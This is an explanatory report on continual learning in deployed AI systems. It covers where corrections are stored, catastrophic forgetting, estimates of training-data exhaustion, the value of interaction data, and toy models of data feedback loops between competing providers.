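# Continual learning in deployed AI systems: learning from ongoing work, its effect on capability, and its feedback loops

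## What it means for a deployed AI system to keep learning

Continual learning is lasting improvement from a sequence of experiences, without the loss of earlier abilities. People routinely learn this way at work, but most AI models do not, at least in the strict sense. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and then deploys it. Nothing that users tell the model afterwards changes those weights. Companies do change their models later, but by training and releasing a new version.

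The practice of training a system and then keeping its behavior fixed is older than chatbots. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls it "train-then-fix" and includes AlphaGo among its examples. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its developers had trained it extensively beforehand and then held its way of playing fixed, which was reasonable because the rules of Go do not change. Once deployed, however, a model works for users in offices and codebases, where the rules change all the time and many of them are not in any training text.

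### Weights, training and context

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. Training means giving the network some material, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, adjusting the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeating this an enormous number of times. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point.

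Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing, which gives it most of its general knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and each receives a score based on human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) treats these three stages as a simplified picture of earlier practice. Newer pipelines add further stages but still end in a frozen checkpoint.

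Changing every weight in a large model is expensive, so developers often leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and puts its file size at about that of a short phone video. The comparison also suggests that adapters can adjust what a model already knows but are impractical for teaching it a very different subject.

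Context is the text a model receives for the task at hand, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has opened. It changes what the model produces without changing the weights. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. It is a hard limit, which several companies have raised to between one and two million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). According to Transformer, two million tokens is about 25 novels.

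### One correction, four routes

Suppose a coding assistant at a firm creates a database table and names it "invoices". A developer points out that the firm uses singular table names, so the assistant changes it to "invoice". Whether the assistant names the next table correctly depends on where the correction is stored.

The quickest route is to leave the correction in the session's context, where it takes effect immediately and uses only a few dozen tokens. But it helps only that developer, and only in that session, so on Tuesday the assistant will write "invoices" again. According to Anthropic's documentation, for example, every session of its coding assistant Claude Code begins with a fresh context window. The correction can disappear even sooner if a long session fills the window, because the software then replaces the earlier conversation with a summary that may omit the rule. In *Continual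 Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that a very long context dilutes the model's attention, so a rule can have less effect even while it is still there.

External memory lets an assistant use in later sessions what it was taught in an earlier one. A person or the assistant writes a rule down outside the model, and the software adds the note to the context of later sessions. In Claude Code, developers keep a file of standing instructions, and the assistant adds its own notes from their corrections. The code-hosting company GitHub (2026) describes a similar case with the memory it built for its Copilot assistant. One Copilot agent, while reviewing code, learns the project's pattern for naming log files. A second agent later applies the pattern to a new service, and a third uses it to find the right log when something breaks. Everyone who works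 on the project with the memory switched on benefits from the next session onwards, without anyone retraining the model.

Notes need upkeep. They occupy context, and Anthropic advises keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because the model follows longer ones less reliably. It also warns that notes guide the model but do not bind it, and that the model may choose arbitrarily between two that conflict. Notes also go out of date. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot checks a stored fact against the current code before using it, and the system deletes facts unused for 28 days. (An earlier announcement, GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), said only that memories expire after 28 days.) People can delete notes too. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* explains that deleting a fact about a project removes it for everyone who uses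 memory there.

A local update puts the correction into the weights of the firm's own copy of the model. The firm, or a supplier acting for it, gathers corrections like Monday's, turns them into training examples and trains an adapter on them. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers do this with its Gemini models. Once it works, everyone at the firm gets singular table names without a note taking up room in the context. It is slower than writing a note, since someone must collect the data, run the training and test the result before anything improves, and a single correction is hardly worth a training run. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a month's record of one deployment is very little to train on, perhaps enough to bring out knowledge the model already has but not to teach it new things reliably. The essay adds that when the supplier releases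 a better base model, the firm must train its private version again, whereas it can give its written notes directly to the new model. Later training can also overwrite a local update. If the update teaches the model something wrong, the firm can't simply delete it as it would a bad note, because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nobody knows how to remove a bad lesson from the weights reliably.

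In a shared update, the provider trains the model on Monday's exchange along with records from many other customers, and every copy of the model gets the result. Any user might benefit, including firms that never made the correction. The wait is usually long. Behdin and colleagues note that most providers of language models release new ones every few months, although Cursor, a maker of coding tools, has updated its code-completion model every two hours or so. The provider has to collect and filter the data, train the model, and test it again before release. It also has to guard against hostile users, who, as Transformer observes, could easily teach the model to be racist if every reaction fed straight into the weights.

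The assistant would probably not learn the naming rule this way. Developers at another firm, which names its tables in the plural, are correcting it in the opposite direction, and the two sets of corrections largely cancel out when pooled. The assistant could still learn something more general, such as a habit of looking at the existing tables before naming a new one. Shared updates suit lessons that hold across users, but much of what a new employee learns in the first month is specific to one workplace.

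### What counts as continual learning

Researchers disagree about whether all four routes deserve the name. The classical definition, as Hou and colleagues set it out, concerns weights only. Tasks $\mathcal{T}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{T}_K$ arrive one after another, each with its own distribution of data $\mathcal{D}_k$ and its own measure of error, the loss $\mathcal{L}_k$. At step $k$ the learner updates its weights with little or no access to the data from earlier steps. The aim is to keep the total expected error on everything so far,

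$$\sum_{i \le k} \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_i}[\mathcal{L}_i],$$

as low as possible. A learner that masters task $k$ and ruins task 1 has therefore failed. The survey finds three assumptions underneath this set-up: that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that ability resides in the weights, and that the updates use gradients, the calculation which shows in which direction to adjust each weight. In its view these reflect how the field grew up, and the goal itself does not require them.

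There is a practical reason to define continual learning as a change to a model's weights: once the weights change, the model in use is no longer the one inspectors tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative separates continual learning from memory features because a model that recalls a user's name is only looking something up, which leaves its weights unchanged. Transformer also takes this view and compares a model with notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form memories and tattoos clues on his body.

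Others define continual learning by what the system can do later. Asawa calls it "sample-efficient online learning" that stays stable over long horizons, meaning that the system learns from few examples, while it works, and keeps what it learned. He counts context, external memory and weights as three places where the learning can happen. *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues for context alone. *When Memories Get Good* goes furthest, arguing that context plus good notes can replace weight changes in most practical work. Its author gives a rough calculation with admittedly invented figures. If half of a million-token window is kept free for the current task, and the system does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes for each, the other half lasts 50 days. By then, a new model may have arrived that can compress the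 notes and carry on. The calculation covers only storage, not whether a model can choose the right things to write down, and the author concedes that current models are not very good at this.

In their survey, Hou and colleagues take a position in between, which depends on who does the learning. If the developer adds the naming rule to the instruction file, the assistant's work improves, but a person drew the lesson. If the assistant writes the note itself after the correction, its own experience has changed its later behaviour, and Hou and colleagues accept in principle that this can be continual learning without any change to the weights. They still regard most of what products do today as a functional substitute for continual learning, partly because a rule file written for one project transfers poorly to another.

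The broad sense of continual learning is more useful for judging whether a deployed system gets better through work, because a test that looked only at weights would miss most of what current products do. The narrow sense matters more for safety testing, which depends on whether the tested model is still the one in use.

### Forgetting, and the pull between keeping and acquiring

Developers freeze weights largely because of catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many skills, so training a network on new material changes weights that old abilities depend on, and those abilities can collapse. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in small networks in 1989, and it persists in large language models. The firm with the local update might find that its copy now names every table correctly but has become worse at a programming language that was missing from the new training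 examples. Researchers have many methods for limiting the damage, such as mixing old material in with the new, but none has eliminated the problem.

Researchers describe a tension between stability and plasticity. A learner needs enough stability to keep what it knows and enough plasticity to take in what is new, and more of one tends to mean less of the other. An assistant that learns by keeping notes faces the same tension. If the firm switches to plural table names, an assistant that keeps following its stored rule will be wrong every time, but one that rewrites the rule after every remark will drop a good convention because a single developer mistyped. Asawa uses a similar case, in which a migration renames a database's columns and the experience that used to save an agent work now makes its queries fail. Adding more memory does not help there, because the agent has to work out which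 of its beliefs are out of date.

Hou and colleagues describe a consistent tradeoff between storing lessons in a system's weights, in external memory, and in its context. At each step from weights to context, lessons become easier to write and easier for a person to read, but the system recalls them less reliably and runs out of room sooner. Recall from weights stays reliable only until the weights are trained again, and a system that learns continually through its weights is always training them.

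### Three claims

Much of the argument about learning after release depends on three claims, and any one of them could be false without all the others being false.

People close to the field have disagreed sharply about whether deployed systems can learn from their work in a way that lasts and adds up. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas later predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the whole question is a distraction because larger systems will end up with something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

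Another claim is that interaction data will replace written text as the main source of improvement, because AI developers are running short of fresh text. Interaction data are records of what users asked for, what the system did, how it turned out and how people reacted. This claim depends on shared updates, since a note in one firm's files doesn't train the shared model. It also depends on the records containing a usable signal. Monday's correction contains one because the developer said what was wrong, but a suggestion that a developer accepts without reading contains much less signal.

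The last claim is that advantage compounds. A system with more work gathers more data, the data make it better, and the better system attracts still more work, a cycle known as a data feedback loop. Hou and colleagues report an ambitious version, in which a model that pooled the lessons of all its copies would in effect learn every job at once. The provider's advantage depends a good deal on where the lessons are stored. The provider keeps whatever it trains into its shared weights, but customers keep lessons stored in a text file and can take them elsewhere. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can read AGENTS.md, an instruction file that other coding agents also use, so a project prepared for them works without changes. A firm that has written its naming rule in that file can keep the rule when it changes suppliers.

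## Estimates of whether data from use will replace written text as the main training material

The case for interaction data usually starts from a shortage of something else. Language models got their general knowledge from text that people had already written, and the largest models have now been through a good part of it. The argument has four premises:

1. The stock of human-written text is finite and grows slowly.
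2. The amount of text that developers use for training grows much faster.
3. Developers can stretch the stock by training on the same text several times, or by having models write more, but the returns diminish.
4. People never write down much of what their jobs require, so even the whole stock would leave models unable to do those jobs.

If all four hold, the missing knowledge has to come from another source. Deployed systems encounter it every day, but developers could also pay experts, build simulated workplaces, or find methods that need less data, so interaction data would not necessarily become the main training material.

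### How long the text will last

The best-known estimates of when developers will run out of text for training come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks trends in AI. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) later estimated the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

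The newer calculation starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. Villalobos and colleagues multiply that by the plain text on an average page (7,000 bytes) and divide by four, because a token is about four bytes. This gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. When they account for the uncertainty in each number, they get 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much web text is poor, and they think developers can use only 10% to 40% of it without hurting the model. But developers can train on the same text more than once, which they count as up to a fivefold increase.

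On the demand side, the training sets of notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. This growth follows from how developers spend computing power, or compute, which they measure in FLOP (single steps of arithmetic). Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, and the most efficient use of a given amount of compute is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. Together these give

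$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C},$$

where $D$ is the number of tokens and $C$ the compute. Data therefore grows with the square root of compute. According to Epoch AI, the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which implies 2.2-fold growth in data and so fits the trend fairly well. The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Four years of 2.4-fold growth takes that to about 330 trillion, which is roughly why the median date for using up the text is 2028.

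When demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock delays the shortage by less than ten months, so even a large uncertainty about the stock has a limited effect on the projected date. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding everything on closed social platforms and in messaging apps would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and doing so would gravely violate the privacy of the people who wrote it. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of five in this way brings the shortage forward by a year.

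Running out of text here means that a single training run uses all the text there is. It does not mean that models stop improving, and Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to find a way past the limit.

### Stretching the text that exists

Repeating training text works better than early warnings suggested. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to nine billion weights and found that four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, but the benefit fades with further passes. Scarce text can be repeated more when it is only part of a larger mix. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) puts the best number of passes as high as 15 to 20 for large training budgets. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, 2026) reports that, when fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning, repeating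 a small set can replace collecting a larger one, which is expensive.

Developers also discard most web text before training, but they may not need to. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five common filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample. They then trained models of several sizes on the raw and filtered versions. The smallest models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million weights or more eventually did best on the raw sample. Some of these larger models also improved when the researchers added pages whose words had been shuffled.

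They extrapolate that the unfiltered version of a 240-trillion-token archive could become the best choice at about $10^{30}$ FLOP, which is 20 times the compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expect the text to run out. The largest sample in the experiments held only ten billion tokens, so the prediction extends far beyond the evidence. If it is right, the usable stock would be between 2.5 and 10 times as large as Epoch assumed, which would delay the point at which text runs out by one to three years at the present rate of growth.

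*Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German text, found that several passes over a small, carefully filtered set beat one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one, and that the small set was still giving gains after seven passes. This is compatible with the results of Mohri and colleagues, who also found that filtering works better until both the model and the training run are large. Filtering therefore makes sense for a developer with a modest budget, but perhaps not for one with an enormous budget.

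Repeating training text brings diminishing returns, but later than people once thought. The value of training on text written by models is harder to judge. Such text is plentiful and has worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the result. Outside those fields, the evidence that Villalobos and colleagues review is mixed, partly because a model trained repeatedly on model output can produce text that is less like human writing.

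### How much of past progress came from data

A shortage of data would not matter much if better data had contributed little to past progress. In the essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an AI researcher argued from experience in the field that better data had contributed far more than most changes to the models themselves. Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

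For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model, with that year's improvements in design and training, and one public collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection is OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole internet and uses a trained filter to select pages likely to improve a model. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

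The newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, so a model trained on it needed about a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. The newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, 50 million times as much compute as the experiment used. Patel and Han suspect that the advantage from data shrinks in large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. This is consistent with what Mohri and colleagues found about filters. Patel and Han also think that compute efficiency understates the value of model research, because much of that research went into making very large training runs possible. The choice of test may also favour data. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which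 a quality filter raised benchmark scores without improving a model's predictions of high-quality text.

A more basic limit is that all the experiment's gains came from collecting and selecting web pages, and none came from records of use. The result makes it more plausible that AI progress depends on finding better data, but it doesn't show where the next supply will come from. Patel and Han call synthetic data the crucial open question, but they did not test it.

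### The argument from experience

The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known argument that experience will be the next source of training data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience. They write that in mathematics, coding and science "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*).

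"Welcome to the Era of Experience" defines experience much more broadly than interaction data. It builds on AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that had no customers and learned by attempting proofs and having a program check them. An era of experience could therefore arrive without records of use playing a large part in it.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn from their own experience, so both have a stake in the idea. On Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast episode from 2026, Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake". He based this on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation that it must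 keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. A program that generates synthetic data, he argues, can only produce a small world, which leaves out details such as how a particular robot's motors wear down or what the person across the table is thinking.

Javed objects that someone has to know which synthetic data is good. He gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. A human expert would have to work out what useful data for the drone should look like before anyone could generate it. The drone could instead fly around and learn from the echoes.

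The interviewer replied that several self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and that it works. Javed answered that a large team of engineers had to build the simulator, find where it differed from real roads and correct it, probably many times. He does not object to simulators, but wants agents to learn their own. His answer is fair, but he concedes that simulation works wherever a company thinks the engineers are worth paying for.

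### Tasks that a model can grind

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) argues that running models for users does almost nothing to improve them, although it takes an estimated 30% to 50% of AI companies' compute. Deployment is also the only place where a model can learn what happens inside the organisations that use it, what people want it for and which mistakes it tends to make. Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more classroom case studies but has never been allowed to take an internship. It is reasonable to say that companies throw away the data from most of the work that models do, but there are exceptions, such as Cursor, which retrains its code-completion model on its users' reactions.

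The essay distinguishes between tasks that are verifiable and tasks that are "grindable". A task is verifiable if a computer can check whether the model succeeded. It is grindable if the model can also attempt it thousands of times, in parallel and from an identical starting point. Adding a feature to a program is both, because a developer can give each of a thousand agents its own copy of the code. Ordering something from Amazon is verifiable, since the item either arrives or doesn't, but it isn't grindable, because Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Patel thinks this difference is an underrated reason why models learned to operate ordinary software more slowly than they learned to code.

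Reinforcement learning may take hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task, so it matters whether the task can be practised repeatedly. A company can build imitation shops and email programs for this practice, and Patel expects this to become much easier once models can write the imitations themselves. But nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times while changing one decision. Each produces a single result, which may take years to arrive. Patel argues that the relevant information for skills like these exists only in real work.

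This argument also points to a problem with interaction data. A deployed model usually gets one attempt at each request, in circumstances that nobody can recreate. If current training methods need a thousand attempts to learn from a task, they are poorly suited to learning from records of a single attempt. Patel accepts this and concludes that models will have to learn from far fewer examples.

### How far models are from human learning

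In another essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel compares how much data people and AI models learn from. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, though at the bottom of his range, 10 trillion tokens, it is 50,000-fold. He adds that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

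One objection is that evolution trained the human brain in advance. Patel answers that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, of which only 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Evolution may have found a good way of learning, but the genome is too small to hold what a trained network stores. Another objection is that the count leaves out everything people see and touch, which might add tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf miss much of this and are no less intelligent.

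The objection that bears most on future models is that larger ones learn more from each example, and the brain, with some 100 trillion connections, is larger than any of them. Patel replies with the standard formula for a model's loss, in which the number of weights $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ contribute separately:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is error that no model could avoid, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to experiments. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term and leave the data term unchanged. Compared with a model that has the best balance of size and data, it could reach the same loss with less data by a factor of $(1+\beta/\alpha)^{1/\beta}$. With the exponents from the Chinchilla study, which established the formula (about 0.34 for weights and 0.28 for data), the factor is roughly 8.5. Patel gives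 it as about 10. Both figures are far too small to close the gap if the formula holds at such sizes, which nobody has tested.

### How much users write

The amount that users write in a year is the number of users, times the messages each sends in a year, times the average length of a message. A rough estimate can start from a published figure for how much text models generate in reply. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI alone generates 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year at 0.8 words per token.

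Users generally write less than they get back. If we assume, without a measurement, that they write one word for every five they receive, they produce about nine trillion tokens a year. That is what 200 million people would write if each sent five 20-word messages a day. It is 3% of Epoch's 300-trillion-token stock, but nearly the size of a single training set from 2024. Use has grown a great deal since then. Ten times as much use would give 90 trillion tokens a year, and users would then write as much as the whole stock in a little over three years.

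The comparison overstates how much usable interaction data there is relative to written text, because Epoch had already removed poor text from its stock. The table applies some discounts to the nine trillion tokens of interaction data. The shares are guesses meant to illustrate how quickly the total shrinks.

| Text remaining | Assumed share kept | Tokens per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything users write | all | 9 trillion |
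| After removing near-duplicates | one half | 4.5 trillion |
| After privacy exclusions | one half | 2.3 trillion |
| With a visible outcome | one tenth | 0.2 trillion |

Duplicates are common because people ask for the same things. A model learns little more from a million requests to fix a spreadsheet formula than from a few thousand, even if each person words the request differently. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, 2026) derives formulas for how far a model falls short of its expected improvement when its training text contains too few distinct meanings. Privacy further reduces the usable data, because some customers refuse to let a provider train on their work and others send material that the provider could not safely use.

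The largest loss comes from missing data on outcomes. Someone who asks for a draft contract usually copies it and closes the window. A dispute three years later may show whether the contract was any good, but the provider will never hear about it.

Some users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but a click carries very little information. A rating carries at most one bit, when both options are equally likely, and about half a bit on average if nine ratings in ten are positive. The best small model trained by Mohri and colleagues on raw web text had an average loss of 3.37, or nearly five bits per token. By that measure, a written correction of 20 tokens contains up to 100 bits, though many of them reflect the choice of words rather than the content of the correction. A rating also applies to the whole reply, so the developer can't tell which sentence the user liked.

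Counting only what users type leaves out the most promising records. When a coding agent changes a program, runs the tests and reads the errors, the log contains far more than the developer's request, and the test results show what worked without the user having to rate the result. But programming is also the field where companies can most easily build their own practice tasks.

### What else developers could use

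Practice tasks are the main alternative to data from use. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) judged that a shortage of useful training environments was holding back reinforcement learning, and that companies were quickly building more. In a training environment, unlike in work for a customer, a model can attempt the same problem as often as the developer likes, and its failures harm nobody. The companies are betting that enough of this practice will produce general skill at planning and recovering from mistakes, which a model could then apply to work that nobody can simulate. Patel doubts that it will but calls this an open question.

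Paid experts supply much of the training data that environments can't. According to Patel, companies such as Mercor and Surge hire specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings and explain their reasoning, with hundreds of experts for each skill. The industry earns billions of dollars a year, but it can't match the web's volume of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Experts can, however, demonstrate a task from start to finish and explain why a result is good, which customers in a hurry rarely do. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that covering every human skill with expert examples and purpose-built environments would take a very long time and cost an inordinate amount.

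Better sample efficiency, meaning more learning from each example, would weaken the premise that models need ever more data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that software progress consists largely of getting the same ability from less compute and less data, so a limit on data would slow AI progress without stopping it. Existing techniques already provide some gains. *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute* finds that when text is fixed and compute is unlimited, making more passes over the text or adding more weights eventually makes a model worse because it memorises the text. Setting the penalty on large weights to 30 times its usual value prevents this, and combining several separately trained models helps further.

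Better sample efficiency would reduce the need for data from use, because a method that learns more from each page makes existing web text last longer. However, it could also make records of use worth training on, since it would let a model learn from a single lawsuit or product launch, and interaction data consists mostly of such one-off events.

### Valuable data and dominant data

Good evidence supports the claim that interaction data is valuable. Some of what a model needs to know appears nowhere else, and Villalobos and colleagues think models will probably need to learn from the real world, possibly including users' messages, to surpass human knowledge of it. But they consider synthetic data and transfer from other kinds of data more promising ways to overcome the shortage of text.

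The claim that interaction data will become the main training material has much weaker support. Such data looks unlikely to supply most training tokens for years unless logs of agents' work are counted in full, and models wrote most of the text in those logs. It could contribute more than written text to improving models in fields where practice tasks are poor and the provider learns the outcomes quickly. Customer support may be one such field, since customers tend to write again if their problem persists. In law and politics, practice tasks are poor, but the provider does not learn the outcomes quickly.

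Even very good records may do little for a shared model, because lessons that hold in only one workplace, like the rule for naming tables, largely cancel out when pooled with lessons from other workplaces. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Javed complained about this in Cursor, saying he wants to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. Much of what people never write down applies only to their own workplace, and a firm that keeps it for its own copy of the model adds nothing to the data that everyone else trains on.

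## Economic and mathematical models of compounding advantage

Whether the provider with the most interaction data pulls further ahead depends on how much the extra data improves its model, how many customers switch because of the improvement, and how much of it rivals can copy. All three are hard to measure, so much of the argument relies on formal models, which derive conclusions from stated assumptions. These models can't be used to predict what will happen in the AI market, but they show how large each effect would have to be for a lead to grow.

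### Unequal opportunities, feedback and pooling

Suppose two companies sell coding assistants, and one assistant comes preinstalled in a popular code editor. The preinstalled assistant gets four times as much work as its rival, however good either of them is. This fixed difference in opportunities gives it four times as much experience, so it will probably stay ahead. But its advantage doesn't compound, because getting better brings it no extra work.

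In a data feedback loop, an assistant gets more work when it improves. One way to tell whether a leading assistant's advantage comes from such a loop or from its opportunities is to ask whether it would keep its customers if it got worse. If it would, its lead comes from its opportunities.

Pooling what many copies learn, through shared updates, lets a model gather experience much faster than a person can. This doesn't favour one provider over another, since both can do it, but it makes a large market share more useful. If assistants instead kept everything they learned in each customer's own files, a new customer would gain nothing from choosing an assistant with a million users over one with a thousand.

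### The pooling argument

In the best-known case for pooling what a model's copies learn, Dwarkesh Patel argued in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that it could produce a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In his account, this would require no further inventions once models can learn on the job, whereas the more familiar kind of intelligence explosion depends on AI systems doing AI research and designing ever better successors.

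Patel's argument assumes a model that can learn from work as a person does, an ability Patel doubted that more data on office work could replace. Companies would put copies of the model into jobs throughout the economy, and each copy would get better at its own job. Unlike human workers, the copies could combine what they had learned, so one model would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel concluded that this model might "functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly" without any further progress in algorithms.

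Many copies can become one very capable model only if lessons from one job are useful in others. Suppose that a model's error rate falls by 21% whenever its experience grows tenfold. If every lesson transfers, each of a thousand copies that pool their experience will make about half as many errors as a copy that learns alone. If only one lesson in a hundred transfers, each copy gets the benefit of about eleven copies' experience, and its error rate is only 21% lower than if it learned alone. This calculation covers skill within a job but not breadth across jobs, which is a large part of Patel's point, since no person knows every job.

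Patel's conclusion may depend more on the premise of human-like learning than on pooling across jobs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, finds the conclusion reasonable in a comment on the essay, but notes that learning from few examples might take a great deal of compute, which would slow everything down. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ soon, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. A model that learned as well as the best people, with the same compute per example, could therefore become vastly superhuman almost immediately, with little need for pooling across jobs.

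The change may also be more gradual than an "explosion". Patel expects companies to release a "broken early version" of continual learning long before a version that learns as well as humans do. Another commenter, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a gradual route in which a company fine-tunes its model every week, and later every day, on a growing share of data from real jobs.

Patel's argument is about how capable AI could become. It doesn't show whether the largest provider will leave the others behind if several providers each pool their copies' experience.

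### A two-system model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Two systems do the same kind of work and learn only from the work they win. System $i$ has experience $D_i$, measured in tasks, and its error rate is

$$e_i = k D_i^{-b},$$

where $k$ is a constant and $b$ sets how quickly experience reduces errors. Customers prefer the system with fewer errors. If $W_i$ is the amount of work that system $i$ wins per month, then

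$$\frac{W_1}{W_2} = \left(\frac{e_2}{e_1}\right)^{g}.$$

The exponent $g$ measures how strongly customers respond to differences in error rates. If $g$ is 1, a system with half its rival's errors gets twice as much work. If $g$ is 10, a system with 1% fewer errors than its rival gets about 10% more work.

Write $R$ for the experience ratio $D_1/D_2$, with system 1 ahead. Putting the error formula into the work formula gives

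$$\frac{W_1}{W_2} = R^{\,bg}.$$

The ratio of the leader's experience to the follower's, $R$, grows only if the ratio of their new experience is higher than $R$. That requires $R^{bg} > R$, which means $bg > 1$ because $R$ is greater than 1. If $bg$ is less than 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1 and the follower catches up.

With $b = 0.1$, ten times the experience multiplies the error rate by $10^{-0.1}$, or about 0.79, so the leader makes about 21% fewer errors. To keep its tenfold lead, the leader must win ten times as much work because of that 21% difference, which happens when $g = 10$. The lead widens only if $g$ is greater than 10.

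In the table, the leader starts with ten times the follower's experience. The table shows the ratio once the follower has gathered ten times its own starting experience.

| Customer response ($g$) | Leader's work per task won by the follower, at the start | Experience ratio later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 16 | 81 |

When $g$ is 5, the leader still adds more experience than the follower every month. Its lead in tasks roughly doubles over the period in the table, but the ratio of its experience to the follower's falls from 10 to 2.8. The errors depend on this ratio, so a leader's advantage in quality can disappear even while it keeps collecting more data than anyone else. When $g$ is 12, the follower's share of the work approaches zero, and it never gathers more than about 146 times its starting experience.

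A feedback loop too weak to cause runaway growth can still enlarge a fixed advantage. The preinstalled assistant in the earlier example gets four times the work at equal quality. Without feedback, the experience ratio settles at 4, which means 13% fewer errors. With $g = 5$, it settles where $R = 4R^{0.5}$, which gives a ratio of 16 and 24% fewer errors. The ratio stops growing at 16, although its climb from 4 might be mistaken for runaway growth.

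The result depends heavily on how errors fall with experience. The data exponent in the Chinchilla formula is about 0.28, and with that value $g$ would only have to exceed 3.6. But the exponent applies only to the part of a model's loss that training can remove. If some errors are unavoidable, both systems approach the same minimum as they gain experience, and customers have less and less reason to prefer the leader. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) fits four curves to model performance, including a power law with an added constant, and on all four each extra example helps less than the one before.

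### Copying and forgetting

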